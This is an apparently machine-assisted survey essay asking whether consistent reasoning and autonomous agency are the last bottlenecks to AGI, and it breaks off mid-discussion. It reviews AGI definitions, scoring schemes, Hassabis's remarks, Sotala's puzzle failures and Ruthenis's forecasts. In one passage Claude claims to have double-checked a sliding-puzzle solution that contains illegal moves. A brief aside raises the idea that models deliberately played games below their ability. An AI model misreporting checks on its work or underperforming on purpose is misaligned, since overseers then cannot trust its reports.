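# Reasoning consistency and agency as bottlenecks to artificial general intelligence

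## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers disagree about when a system would qualify, but several who think none does yet point to the same two gaps. Current systems do not reason consistently across what they know, so one answer can contradict another or ignore a fact the system just accepted. They also tend to go wrong when pursuing a goal through many steps without help. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the shortcomings that separate present systems from AGI.

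The claim that these gaps are bottlenecks has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, AGI cannot arrive until both gaps close, whatever happens to the other abilities. A system that was clearly AGI but still contradicted itself would refute this. In the weak form, consistency and agency are only the slowest abilities to improve, and so probably the last to reach human level. This would be false if some other ability lagged further behind. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) think continual learning does, because they expect the ability to keep learning after training to be harder to fix than reasoning. Neither form specifies whether steady improvement of present methods would be enough to close the gaps or whether a new method would be needed.

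### The systems in question

Most of the argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes an answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random from the likely candidates, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first ones in 2024. Khoja and Hiscott write that GPT-4, a 2023 model without this training, struggled with simple logic puzzles, while GPT-5, a 2025 reasoning model, came close to human fluency on them, at least in text.

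Much of that training is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose result a program can check, such as code with tests or a formal proof. The model attempts a task many times, the program marks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the successful attempts more likely. Choosing a research direction is a judgment task, and the method applies to it much less directly because no program can quickly check the result.

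To act, a model needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to work. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it the harness and include in it the instructions, the memory store, the rules for retrying and the handling of passwords and permissions. They stress that a test score reflects the model and harness together. In SWE-agent, a project they cite, researchers gave a language model commands designed for it to search, edit and test code, and found that the interface's design materially affected the model's performance. So when an agent fails at a long task, the fault may lie in the model or the scaffold. Earlier systems left decisions about tool use to the scaffold, but *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent design, describes a shift towards training models to make those decisions themselves.

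### Four things called consistency

The word "consistent" covers four different properties in this literature.

Reasoning consistency, in the strict sense, means agreement between related facts and conclusions. Suppose a user tells a model that a firm has moved its head office from Paris to Tokyo. The model repeats the new address correctly, then suggests ringing the head office at 3 p.m. Paris time, when it is late evening in Tokyo. Akinrele and colleagues say that models often fail in this way, retrieving facts without carrying an update through to related beliefs. They cite Belief-R, which tests whether models revise a conclusion when new information bears on it. Many models struggled, and those more ready to revise were often worse at keeping conclusions that should have stayed the same.

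Stability under rewording is a separate property. A model that picks 5.9 as the larger of 5.9 and 5.11 should also put 5.9 last when a user asks for the two in ascending order. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small changes in phrasing, formatting or the length of the surrounding text can turn a right answer into a confident wrong one, and users find it hard to predict which changes will. Memorisation is one possible cause. If a developer has trained a model on material very like a test, the model may have learned the test's wording better than its subject, so *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to rephrase their questions.

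Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. An agent is unreliable if, given identical instructions, it books the right flight on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday. If an agent succeeds on 80% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test built on customer-service tasks, where systems that sometimes completed a task scored much worse when they had to complete it on every repeated trial.

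The last sense of consistency is even ability across subjects, the opposite of which is called jagged intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a system that might write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described this kind of unevenness when he told the technology publication Big Technology in January 2025 that systems were "not consistent across the board". A study of whether systems contradict themselves is not direct evidence for or against his complaint.

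A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia on every run, however the question is worded, is stable and reliable but wrong. If it also places the Australian parliament in Sydney, its answers agree with each other and are still wrong. A chess program can be perfectly repeatable but useless at everything except chess.

### Agency and its parts

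Agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without help. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes it as a loop in which the agent forms a goal, acts, observes the result, updates its picture of the situation and compares that picture with the goal. A step too large to carry out directly becomes a subgoal with a loop of its own. In the paper's example, an office task, an agent pulling usage data for a set of software tools has to find each tool's dashboard, export the activity reports, deal with the tools that offer no export, and merge everything into one comparable sheet.

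An agent needs four abilities to keep such a loop on course. It must set workable subgoals. It must keep to the original goal, so that an hour spent on a broken dashboard does not turn into a project to repair it. It must notice errors, such as an export that covers the wrong month. And it must change the plan when the plan stops working. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, classes goal setting, planning and flexibility as executive functions. It places noticing and correcting errors under metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

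Burnell and colleagues class tool use with producing text and speech, as a skill in carrying out actions that a system can have without being able to decide which actions are worth taking. Zhu and Cai add that a model can issue a correctly formed command and still fail to complete the task because it chose the wrong subgoal, lost track of something it had learned earlier or stopped too soon.

Agency, as the bottleneck claim uses the term, does not require a system to choose its own goals. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) distinguishes directed autonomy, or how much a system can accomplish once someone has told it to act, from self-directed behaviour, in which the system chooses its own aims. The bottleneck claim needs only directed autonomy, such as that of an employee who never sets company policy but can run a six-month project alone. Some writers require more. Akinrele and colleagues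 include forming objectives in their definition of autonomy and fault current systems for depending on outside instructions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise reserves the word "agency" for something more than carrying out long tasks.

Researchers usually measure directed agency by time horizon. They time human experts on a set of tasks, run an AI agent on the same tasks, and find the task length at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, commonly 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may take ten minutes or a day. Zhu and Cai consider the measure valuable but list three limits: the tasks are cleaner than most real work, many employers would not accept a 50% success rate, and human working time is used as a proxy for difficulty and doesn't measure how long anyone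 can safely leave the agent alone.

### How a bottleneck works

A bottleneck is a missing ability that limits the whole system however much its other abilities improve. Whether a weak ability is a bottleneck depends on how abilities combine. For example, if a system's three abilities score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, their average is a respectable 0.70, but their minimum is 0.2 and their product is 0.18.

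If the developers raise both strong abilities to 1.0, the average and the product rise slightly, to 0.73 and 0.20, and the minimum stays at 0.2. If they instead raise the weak ability from 0.2 to 0.4, the average rises to 0.77, while the product and the minimum both double.

The average fits cases where strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, as with marks across a school year. The product fits a task that needs every ability in turn, where each can fail independently. The minimum fits cases where the weakest ability alone sets the overall level.

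The strong form of the claim assumes that general intelligence is scored by the minimum across abilities, so strength elsewhere cannot make up for weak consistency or agency. The weak form fits better with the product of the scores. On this form, gains elsewhere still help a little, partial gains in the weak abilities help a lot, and most of the remaining distance lies where progress is slowest. The weak form can hold even if the scores are averaged, though a system might then reach AGI with one gap remaining.

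### Which definitions of AGI contain the claim

Some definitions of AGI make the strong form true automatically. In the same interview, Hassabis defined AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can. People can plan over months and can usually see what follows from the claims they accept, so a system that lacks either ability is not AGI under this definition. The same is true of a system that lacks any other human cognitive ability. The interesting question is then the weak form of the claim, which concerns which gap will take longest to close.

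Burnell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more formally. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, and propose comparing systems on each one with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They argue that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, which is the minimum rule. But they say researchers still have to show how a weakness in a given faculty affects real work.

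Other definitions of AGI require either agency or consistency, but not both. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another framework from Google DeepMind, collects nine earlier definitions. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI has to be "highly autonomous" and better than people at most of the jobs that the economy pays for, which makes agency a requirement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, which includes one kind of consistency.

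Morris and colleagues use a looser standard, under which a "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. They treat autonomy as a separate scale, running from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, because people may build a very capable system and choose to limit what it does on its own. A system could therefore reach their threshold while still being somewhat inconsistent, and without anyone letting it act alone. They do require that it can learn new skills and know when to ask for help.

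Hendrycks and colleagues give the most quantitative definition of AGI. They define it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they take ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, weight each at 10 percentage points, and add up the scores.

| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
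|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the scores describe an earlier generation of systems.

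The two gaps carry little weight in this scheme. Deduction is worth 2 points and planning 1, and GPT-5 received full marks for both. The sample planning question asks for a two-week itinerary through three cities that fits the available flights. It tests whether a system can devise a plan, but not whether it could book the trip, notice a cancelled flight and rearrange the rest. The paper calls an AI that can operate indefinitely on its own "Self-Sustaining AI", and says that it might arrive before or after AGI.

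Adding up points is a form of averaging, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that the total conceals. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores under stricter rules, starting from an earlier version in which GPT-5 had 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gave GPT-5 16%. The harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more, gave it 0%. The 16% is above zero only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If memory storage alone rose to 30% of its maximum, the ordinary average would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean would rise above 50%. Long-term memory is therefore the ability that lowers GPT-5's score under every strict rule, and it is neither of the two gaps in the claim.

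## The case that consistent reasoning is the missing piece

Demis Hassabis lists memory and consistency among the things AI systems still lack. He argues that a general system should not win a medal in an international mathematics contest and then fail a school problem because someone worded it differently. An older argument for consistent reasoning is that facts are useful because they combine, so a system that can't combine them will fail whenever it meets something new.

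### Olympiad medals and school problems

In January 2025 Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), that an AGI should behave consistently and robustly on every cognitive task. That summer Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was just enough for a gold medal. In August he returned to consistency on the Google AI: Release Notes podcast, in *Demis Hassabis on shipping momentum, better evals and world models* (2025). He said the Google model that had reached gold-medal standard could still make avoidable mistakes in high-school maths or fail at simple games, as The Hans India reported in *Google DeepMind CEO*.

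At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis called consistency "probably one of the biggest issues", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO on AI safety, agentic systems at India summit* (2026). Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports that he compared AI systems with human experts on the premise that experts do not usually fail at simpler versions of problems in their own field.

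The medal matters because it rules out the usual explanation for a mistake, which is that the solver hasn't learned the material. A model that solves olympiad problems has plainly learned percentages, so if it gets one wrong because of unusual wording, it has failed to apply something it had learned. Hassabis is describing uneven ability and sensitivity to wording, which are different from contradiction in the strict sense, but sensitivity to wording can lead to contradictions. If a model gives 12 as 15% of 80 in one wording and 14 in another, its answers contradict each other.

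Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve. That makes the medals a poor sign of progress, but it doesn't weaken Hassabis's comparison, since the problems were still far harder than school arithmetic.

Hassabis gave his fullest account of the causes at the end of 2025, in Google DeepMind's podcast *The future of intelligence*. Some failures have simple explanations. For example, a model may miscount the letters in a word because it receives text in chunks that can span several letters. He said developers can fix such faults individually and then see what is left. He was more concerned that reasoning models did not reliably use their thinking time to check their answers. He thought the field was "maybe" halfway there on that problem.

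In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, IBM researcher Francesca Rossi makes the same comparison between olympiad problems and simple arithmetic. She blames deep learning itself, arguing that neural networks pick up statistical patterns without understanding the concepts. She would like a separate logic-based program to check whether a model's answers make sense.

Hassabis's forecasts for AGI have changed more than his view of what it still requires. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he put AGI three to five years away in January 2025 and five to eight years away in February 2026, when he said that developers must fix the jaggedness first. In an April 2026 interview, transcribed in Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said that continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and greater consistency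 were all "going to be required for AGI". At that time he expected AGI around 2030. Later that year he told the Wall Street Journal, in a profile carried by Mint as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, that he expected it within two to three years.

The April interview seems to be his latest clear statement that AGI requires consistency. In late May he still spoke of jagged intelligences, but *2030年AGI倒數計時？* (鉅亨網) listed the weaknesses as understanding of the physical world, long-term planning and memory. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reported the two-to-three-year forecast alongside the gaps he had named in April, including consistency, and attributed his growing confidence partly to progress with autonomous agents. The shorter forecast probably means he expects the consistency gap to close sooner, and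 it is not evidence that he thinks the gap has already closed.

### Why facts have to combine

A lorry driver knows that a bridge has a 7.5-tonne limit and that the lorry weighs 12 tonnes. The driver can work out from these two facts, without being taught, that they need to take another route. People use much of their practical knowledge this way.

A system that stores both facts but does not combine them can learn to avoid the bridge only if someone states that as a third fact. The number of these extra facts grows quickly. A hundred facts make 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2). If one pair in ten has a useful consequence, the system has 495 more facts to learn, and each of those may have consequences of its own.

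Training text states many conclusions outright, so a language model that could not combine facts would still look knowledgeable wherever people had already written the conclusion down. It would fail where nobody had, for example when asked what follows from a limit that a council lowered on a bridge that day. General intelligence is largely the ability to handle such cases, so a system that cannot combine facts is not general, even if it holds a great many of them.

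This argument is convincing for a system that never combines facts. Language models often combine them but miss some combinations. How much that matters depends on which combinations they miss, and nobody can work that out without testing the models.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a classic precursor of this argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were arguing against connectionism, the theory that minds work as networks of simple linked units. They observed that people who have one mental ability also have closely related ones. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Anyone who can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can make the same step with other pairs of statements. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity. They explained it by proposing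 that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that mental rules work on the arrangement of the parts, whatever the parts mean. They argued that a network that merely strengthens associations could learn to understand one of the sentences about John without the other. If its builders gave it thoughts with parts, the network would only be another way to build a symbol-processing machine.

Connectionists replied that a network can represent structure without keeping symbols in separate slots. Paul Smolensky did this by assigning a list of numbers to each word and another to each role (the one who loves, the one who is loved), multiplying each word by its role, and adding up the results. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" then produce different totals, and a further multiplication recovers the word in either role. In 1990 David Chalmers trained a network to turn encoded active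 sentences into passive ones in a single step, without unpacking them first, and it also worked on sentences it hadn't been trained on. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected to Smolensky that showing how a network *can* be systematic doesn't explain why human minds always are.

That objection matters more to psychology than to AI. A developer doesn't need every possible network to combine facts, only the one being trained. Experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni suggest that training makes a large difference. In 2018 they taught networks the command "jump" along with many commands such as "walk twice", and the networks almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small invented languages in which it had to recombine familiar words, and it then did about as well as people on new combinations. It still failed when a command required a longer response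 than any it had practised. Fodor and Pylyshyn identified an ability that general intelligence needs, but they did not show that neural networks can't acquire it.

### How the demand grows with knowledge

A system that learns more also has more ways to contradict itself. Suppose it accepts a hundred statements, and any two of them have a 0.1% chance of conflicting. The statements form 4,950 pairs, so the expected number of contradictions is about five. A thousand statements form 499,500 pairs and, at the same rate, about 500 contradictions. To get back to five with ten times as many statements, the system would have to cut the chance of conflict per pair a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

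Checking every pair of statements would still miss some contradictions. Any two of the statements "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna" can be true together, but all three can't. A hundred statements contain 161,700 groups of three to check.

The 0.1% is an illustration, not a measured contradiction rate. A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes every statement is equally likely to bear on every other. The boiling point of lead cannot conflict with the date of a treaty. If each statement bears on just 20 others, a hundred statements have 1,000 relevant pairs and a thousand have 10,000, so contradictions grow in proportion to the number of statements. The steep growth is realistic only for tightly connected material, such as the evidence in one lawsuit or the code of one program, where almost any detail may affect any other.

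### Sotala's surprising failures

Kaj Sotala's essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) collects cases in which models seemed to have the knowledge they needed but did not use it.

One task was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. The model had to get from one arrangement to another in the fewest moves, sliding one piece at a time into a neighbouring empty square. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, wrote that it had double-checked its solution several times, but the solution moved one piece into an occupied square, and two pieces disappeared and later reappeared. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution and claimed it was the shortest, but the minimum is 15. Fewer moves are impossible because each move shifts one piece by one square, and the six pieces have to travel at least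 15 squares in total.

Sotala then tried starting with a general question about how to find the shortest solution to this kind of puzzle. Claude named a suitable search method. When Sotala gave it the actual puzzle in the next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move answer. Claude already had the knowledge to solve the puzzle, and a small hint was enough to make it do so.

Other cases were more everyday. Several models kept asking a person more than one question at a time after being told to ask only one. The reasoning model o1 repeatedly lost at tic-tac-toe to the same trick. In a story that Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, but later in the scene Claude had her touch the object in her pocket. This is the clearest example of inconsistent reasoning in the strict sense, because Claude had accepted that the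 jacket was in the closet but did not infer that the object was there too.

Sotala inferred that models tend to apply a stock pattern for the type of situation without closely accounting for the details. He granted that developers could train away any one of these failures. But he was worried because so much training had not already covered tasks this simple, which suggested that other unfamiliar tasks would expose similar gaps. For that reason, he wrote, later success on these particular tasks would not change his mind.

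Later models succeeded on several of them. Readers reported that o3 solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program and that o4-mini produced a valid list of 15 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search but answered 23 without running it. GPT-5 without reasoning still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way, but with reasoning it blocked the trap and won. There were also new errors, such as Claude Opus 4 reporting messages of fewer than ten sentences as violations of a ten-sentence maximum. These are mostly single attempts by individual readers, the latest of them on GPT-5, so they are weak evidence of how often any model fails.

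Sotala's prediction is hard to test. If success on the published tasks doesn't count, only fresh tasks can test it, and a determined person can probably find one that a given model fails. A fairer test would be whether new failures become rarer and harder to find. Sotala thought recent models had already improved in this respect.

At first he was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but he lowered that to at most 30% after a discussion with a reader. During the discussion, he noticed that models could often find a mistake once someone pointed it out, so training them to keep checking for contradictions with what came before might catch most of these errors.

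### Whether people are any more consistent

People also contradict themselves, yet they are still considered generally intelligent. Hassabis has at times set a standard for general intelligence that no human meets. He objected to OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as PhD-level and said general intelligence should mean "performing across the board at the PhD level", Analytics India Magazine reported in *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is 'Nonsense'*.

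The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that no finite mind can be perfectly consistent. One way to check whether a set of statements is consistent is to go through every combination of true and false, looking for one that makes them all true. A set of *n* independent statements has 2ⁿ combinations. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even after 20 billion years, it would not finish checking 138 statements. Cleverer methods are much faster for many sets of statements, but people hold far more than 138 beliefs.

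People also fail to connect things they know. One of Cherniak's examples is penicillin. For at least a decade before Alexander Fleming's discovery, microbiologists knew that moulds left clear patches in bacterial cultures and that a clear patch meant no bacteria were growing there. They did not consider that the mould might be releasing something that killed bacteria.

A change of wording or setting can throw people off as well. In experiments published in 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. Some had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. The same idea solves the medical problem, with weak rays aimed from several directions, but most of these students used it only after a hint that the story might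 help. Claude needed a similar hint with the sliding puzzle.

So the strong form of the bottleneck claim fails if consistency means never contradicting oneself. Cherniak requires only that a rational agent draw some of the useful conclusions from its beliefs and remove some of the contradictions that arise.

Those who still think consistency is the missing piece can best reply that people notice and repair contradictions when something depends on it. One of Sotala's readers tried the sliding puzzle in plain text, writing out every thought as a model would. The reader moved pieces into occupied squares, forgot a move and at one point confused the current position with the target. Each time, the reader noticed the error, redrew the grid and went back, eventually reaching a correct 15-move solution and reporting 80% confidence in it. Claude also checked its work but missed the vanishing pieces.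 When Sotala asked about one faulty move, Claude reworded it, but the move was still illegal.

This example involves one determined person, who could also see the grid on a screen, an advantage another reader pointed out. The microbiologists show that people can go years without making even an important connection. Hassabis's narrower claim holds up better, because he was talking about experts in their own field, while Gick and Holyoak's students were new to their problem.

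If repairing errors matters more than avoiding them, a system can make many mistakes and still be general, provided it catches the important ones in time. Noticing errors and changing course without help is also part of agency, so on this version of the argument the two supposed bottlenecks, consistency and agency, partly overlap.

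## The case that autonomous agency is the missing piece

Researchers who think agency is the missing piece are concerned with work that lasts for weeks, unlike a sliding puzzle, which takes minutes and fits on one screen. In such work, an agent has to keep track of a situation that its own earlier decisions have complicated.

### Losing the thread

In *A Bear Case* (2025), the independent AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. He inferred from the models' jagged intelligence that their competence consists of isolated problems whose solutions appeared in the training data, together with close variants of each. He called these memorised solutions templates, and thought that models generalise beyond them much less than people believe.

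A long task moves steadily away from the templates. Ruthenis described this as crossing an inferential distance, roughly the amount of reasoning between what someone knew at the start and what they have to understand now. Suppose a developer is building a hotel booking system. On the first day the ideas are familiar, such as rooms, guests and dates. Three weeks later the developer has decided that a guest can be a company, that one booking can cover parts of several rooms, and that cancelled bookings must stay on file for the tax report. A request for a refund button now involves all three decisions, a combination no textbook describes.

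Over the course of a project, a human developer forms new concepts for it and thinks in them. Ruthenis argues that a model has to describe the situation using the templates it started with, so the description gets longer with every decision until the model loses track of something. *A Bear Case* cites software agents that broke down once a program became complicated enough, and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident.

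One reader of the essay distinguished long jobs from complex ones. Suppose Alice is halfway through a long job when her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable stranger. If Bob can carry on after a quick look at her notes, the job is long but not complex. The reader expected language models to manage jobs like that, but to struggle with jobs where Alice has built up weeks of knowledge that exists nowhere else. Ruthenis replied that few long jobs are so easy to hand over, and that even in those, the agent has to work out what it can safely forget.

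Success on long but tidy tasks therefore doesn't refute his argument. Most time-horizon figures come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ruthenis objected that its test environments were cleaner than real work. METR (2026) concedes part of this, noting that all the tasks in its main set are self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration. It adds that a three-year time horizon could describe either an AI that replaces an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one that does the whole job alone. No task in the set involves a continuing exchange with a person, so the results can't show which of these a model would be.

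### Agency of a fixed length

Reinforcement learning is the obvious remedy. One of Ruthenis's opponents argued that practice on many different long tasks should teach a model the general skill of staying on course. Ruthenis expected this skill to transfer to some extent, but only to tasks up to a certain length.

He based this on the development of reasoning models. A child who learns long addition can add numbers of any length, and he would have expected these models to find a similarly compact method for reasoning at any length. Instead, each model seemed to reason productively only up to some limit, and OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to raise it. He expected agents to follow the same pattern, with each extension needing far more computing power, perhaps exponentially more.

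A steep exponential now looks too pessimistic. If every extra hour of task length doubled the computing power needed, going from one hour to sixteen would multiply it by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. When Ruthenis wrote, agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and by late 2026 they often finish tasks that take a day or more. Developers have not increased total training compute by anywhere near that much. In early 2026 a METR employee wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

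A gentler curve would be consistent with both this progress and Ruthenis's claim that no model has learned the general method. METR thinks there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, which would require horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, but it has little data on what that growth would look like. Ruthenis's view implies that present methods won't produce such growth, however long horizons become.

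### Ruthenis's predictions in December 2026

Two of his predictions were due by the end of 2025. He mostly expected that by then models would beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though he allowed that it might take years. This was too optimistic. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the problems in the three easier tiers. Models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

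He also expected the case for rival views to disappear by the end of 2025. That September, in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He had tried o3 for mathematical research and Claude Opus 4.1 for coding, and found both worse at agency than he had expected. But he still gave about a 20% chance that language models would become a transformative technology or cause a catastrophe, so he had not ruled out the rival views.

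He predicted that the models he expected by 2029 would bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps in test scores. GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would continue the pattern. He was right that OpenAI would not use the name GPT-5 for a model trained with 100 times the compute of GPT-4, so his claim about scale alone remains untested. But his forecast about the products has failed. Mowshowitz calls GPT-5 an incremental step from o3 but a very large improvement on the original GPT-4. GPT-6 arrived in 2026, and Chandra and colleagues found in *TheoPhysEval*, published that October, that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The calculations were unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

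Results in mathematics matter most for his argument, because he expected that longer reasoning would not "solve" mathematics and wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A month earlier OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which computations are hard. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Plenty of mathematics is still open, but these proofs are close enough to the exception he described that his other forecasts need new support.

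These proofs also count against his undated prediction that reports of AI innovations would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He had complained that in one earlier case scientists chose a problem they already knew to be easy, but the Riemann hypothesis is not an easy problem. However, Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the proof is weaker evidence of autonomy than of mathematical ability.

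His longer forecasts are still open. He expected that by the 2030s language models would be very useful tools, but that there would be no AGI, no agents able to do broad ranges of work, and no autonomous engineers ten times as productive as a person. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers were increasingly directing and reviewing. He seems to have expected less from a tool, though this fits his picture of a senior developer supervising a team of AI juniors. He expected a different, successful approach to AI to arrive in five to fifteen years, so that guess can't be proven wrong before 2040.

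Ruthenis's September comment also makes his view hard to test. He granted that a large enough language model might automate AI research and even lead to human extinction, but said it still would not be an AGI, because its internal workings would only approximate general intelligence. He compared the companies that pay experts to write training tasks with Cyc, a project that tried to reach general intelligence by entering common-sense facts by hand and had 30 million of them after 2,000 person-years. In his view, both approaches could work with absurd amounts of resources. But AGI in the usual sense depends only on what a system can do, so an approximation that could do everything a general intelligence can would qualify.

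### Whether models improve more slowly at agentic tasks

In July 2025 Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of agents, argued that language models improve more slowly at tasks that need more agency. He was commenting on *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski on the forum LessWrong. Wyeth thought it was debatable whether models reasoned at undergraduate or graduate level, but clear that they were weak at getting things done. He said Claude had made terrible decisions when running a vending-machine business and that, as far as he knew, no language model had finished a Pokémon game without changes to its scaffold along the way.

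His data came from a METR comparison of time horizons across several kinds of task. Horizons grew exponentially for many of them, but the more agentic kinds were generally years behind. Self-driving, which he considered the most agentic, was improving much more slowly. He inferred that agency as a whole was probably growing slower than exponentially, since by the minimum rule an agent is limited by the first task on which it completely fails. He also suspected that serious research depends on agency, in which case weak agency would hold back AI systems that work on improving AI.

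The METR figures are stronger evidence for a lag in agency than for slower growth. When agents had to operate a computer by looking at its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. That is a lag of about two years (5.3 to 6.6 doublings) if horizons double every four months. But METR found that these horizons were growing at a similar rate to the others. Only driving was clearly slower, with horizons doubling about every 20 months. Driving alone is weak evidence that agency in general improves more slowly, because the data came from Tesla's cars, whose software is not a chat model and has to handle camera input, weather and other drivers.

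Demski answered that Claude's Pokémon results were impressive, given that nobody had trained it for such tasks. Wyeth replied that developers were presenting these systems as general agents, so unfamiliar tasks were the right test. Wyeth added that Pokémon was hardly unfamiliar, since the training data probably included transcripts of people playing it. Another participant pointed out that reinforcement learning with tools had only started to work in late 2024, and thought models trained in 2026 would give the first reasonable view of its limits.

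Wyeth said he would change his mind and give short timelines a probability of at least 75% if agents reached a time horizon of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks. Agents now often finish software tasks of that length. Whether this meets his condition depends on whether the tasks count as realistic, which is the same issue Ruthenis raised when he complained about tidy tests.

Some people in the discussion suggested that the models could have played better but weren't trying to win. Wyeth doubted this, partly because the models didn't seem to have any other goal.

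### Bets that lose whatever happens

A philosophical version of this doubt is whether a language model can have beliefs and desires at all. Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way these models choose their answers makes their forecasts and preferences incoherent, and that they may therefore lack beliefs and desires.

Suppose a model will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. It will buy both for $1.10. Only one ticket can win, so the model gets back $1 and loses $0.10 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The loss shows that the model's two prices are inconsistent, since the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1.

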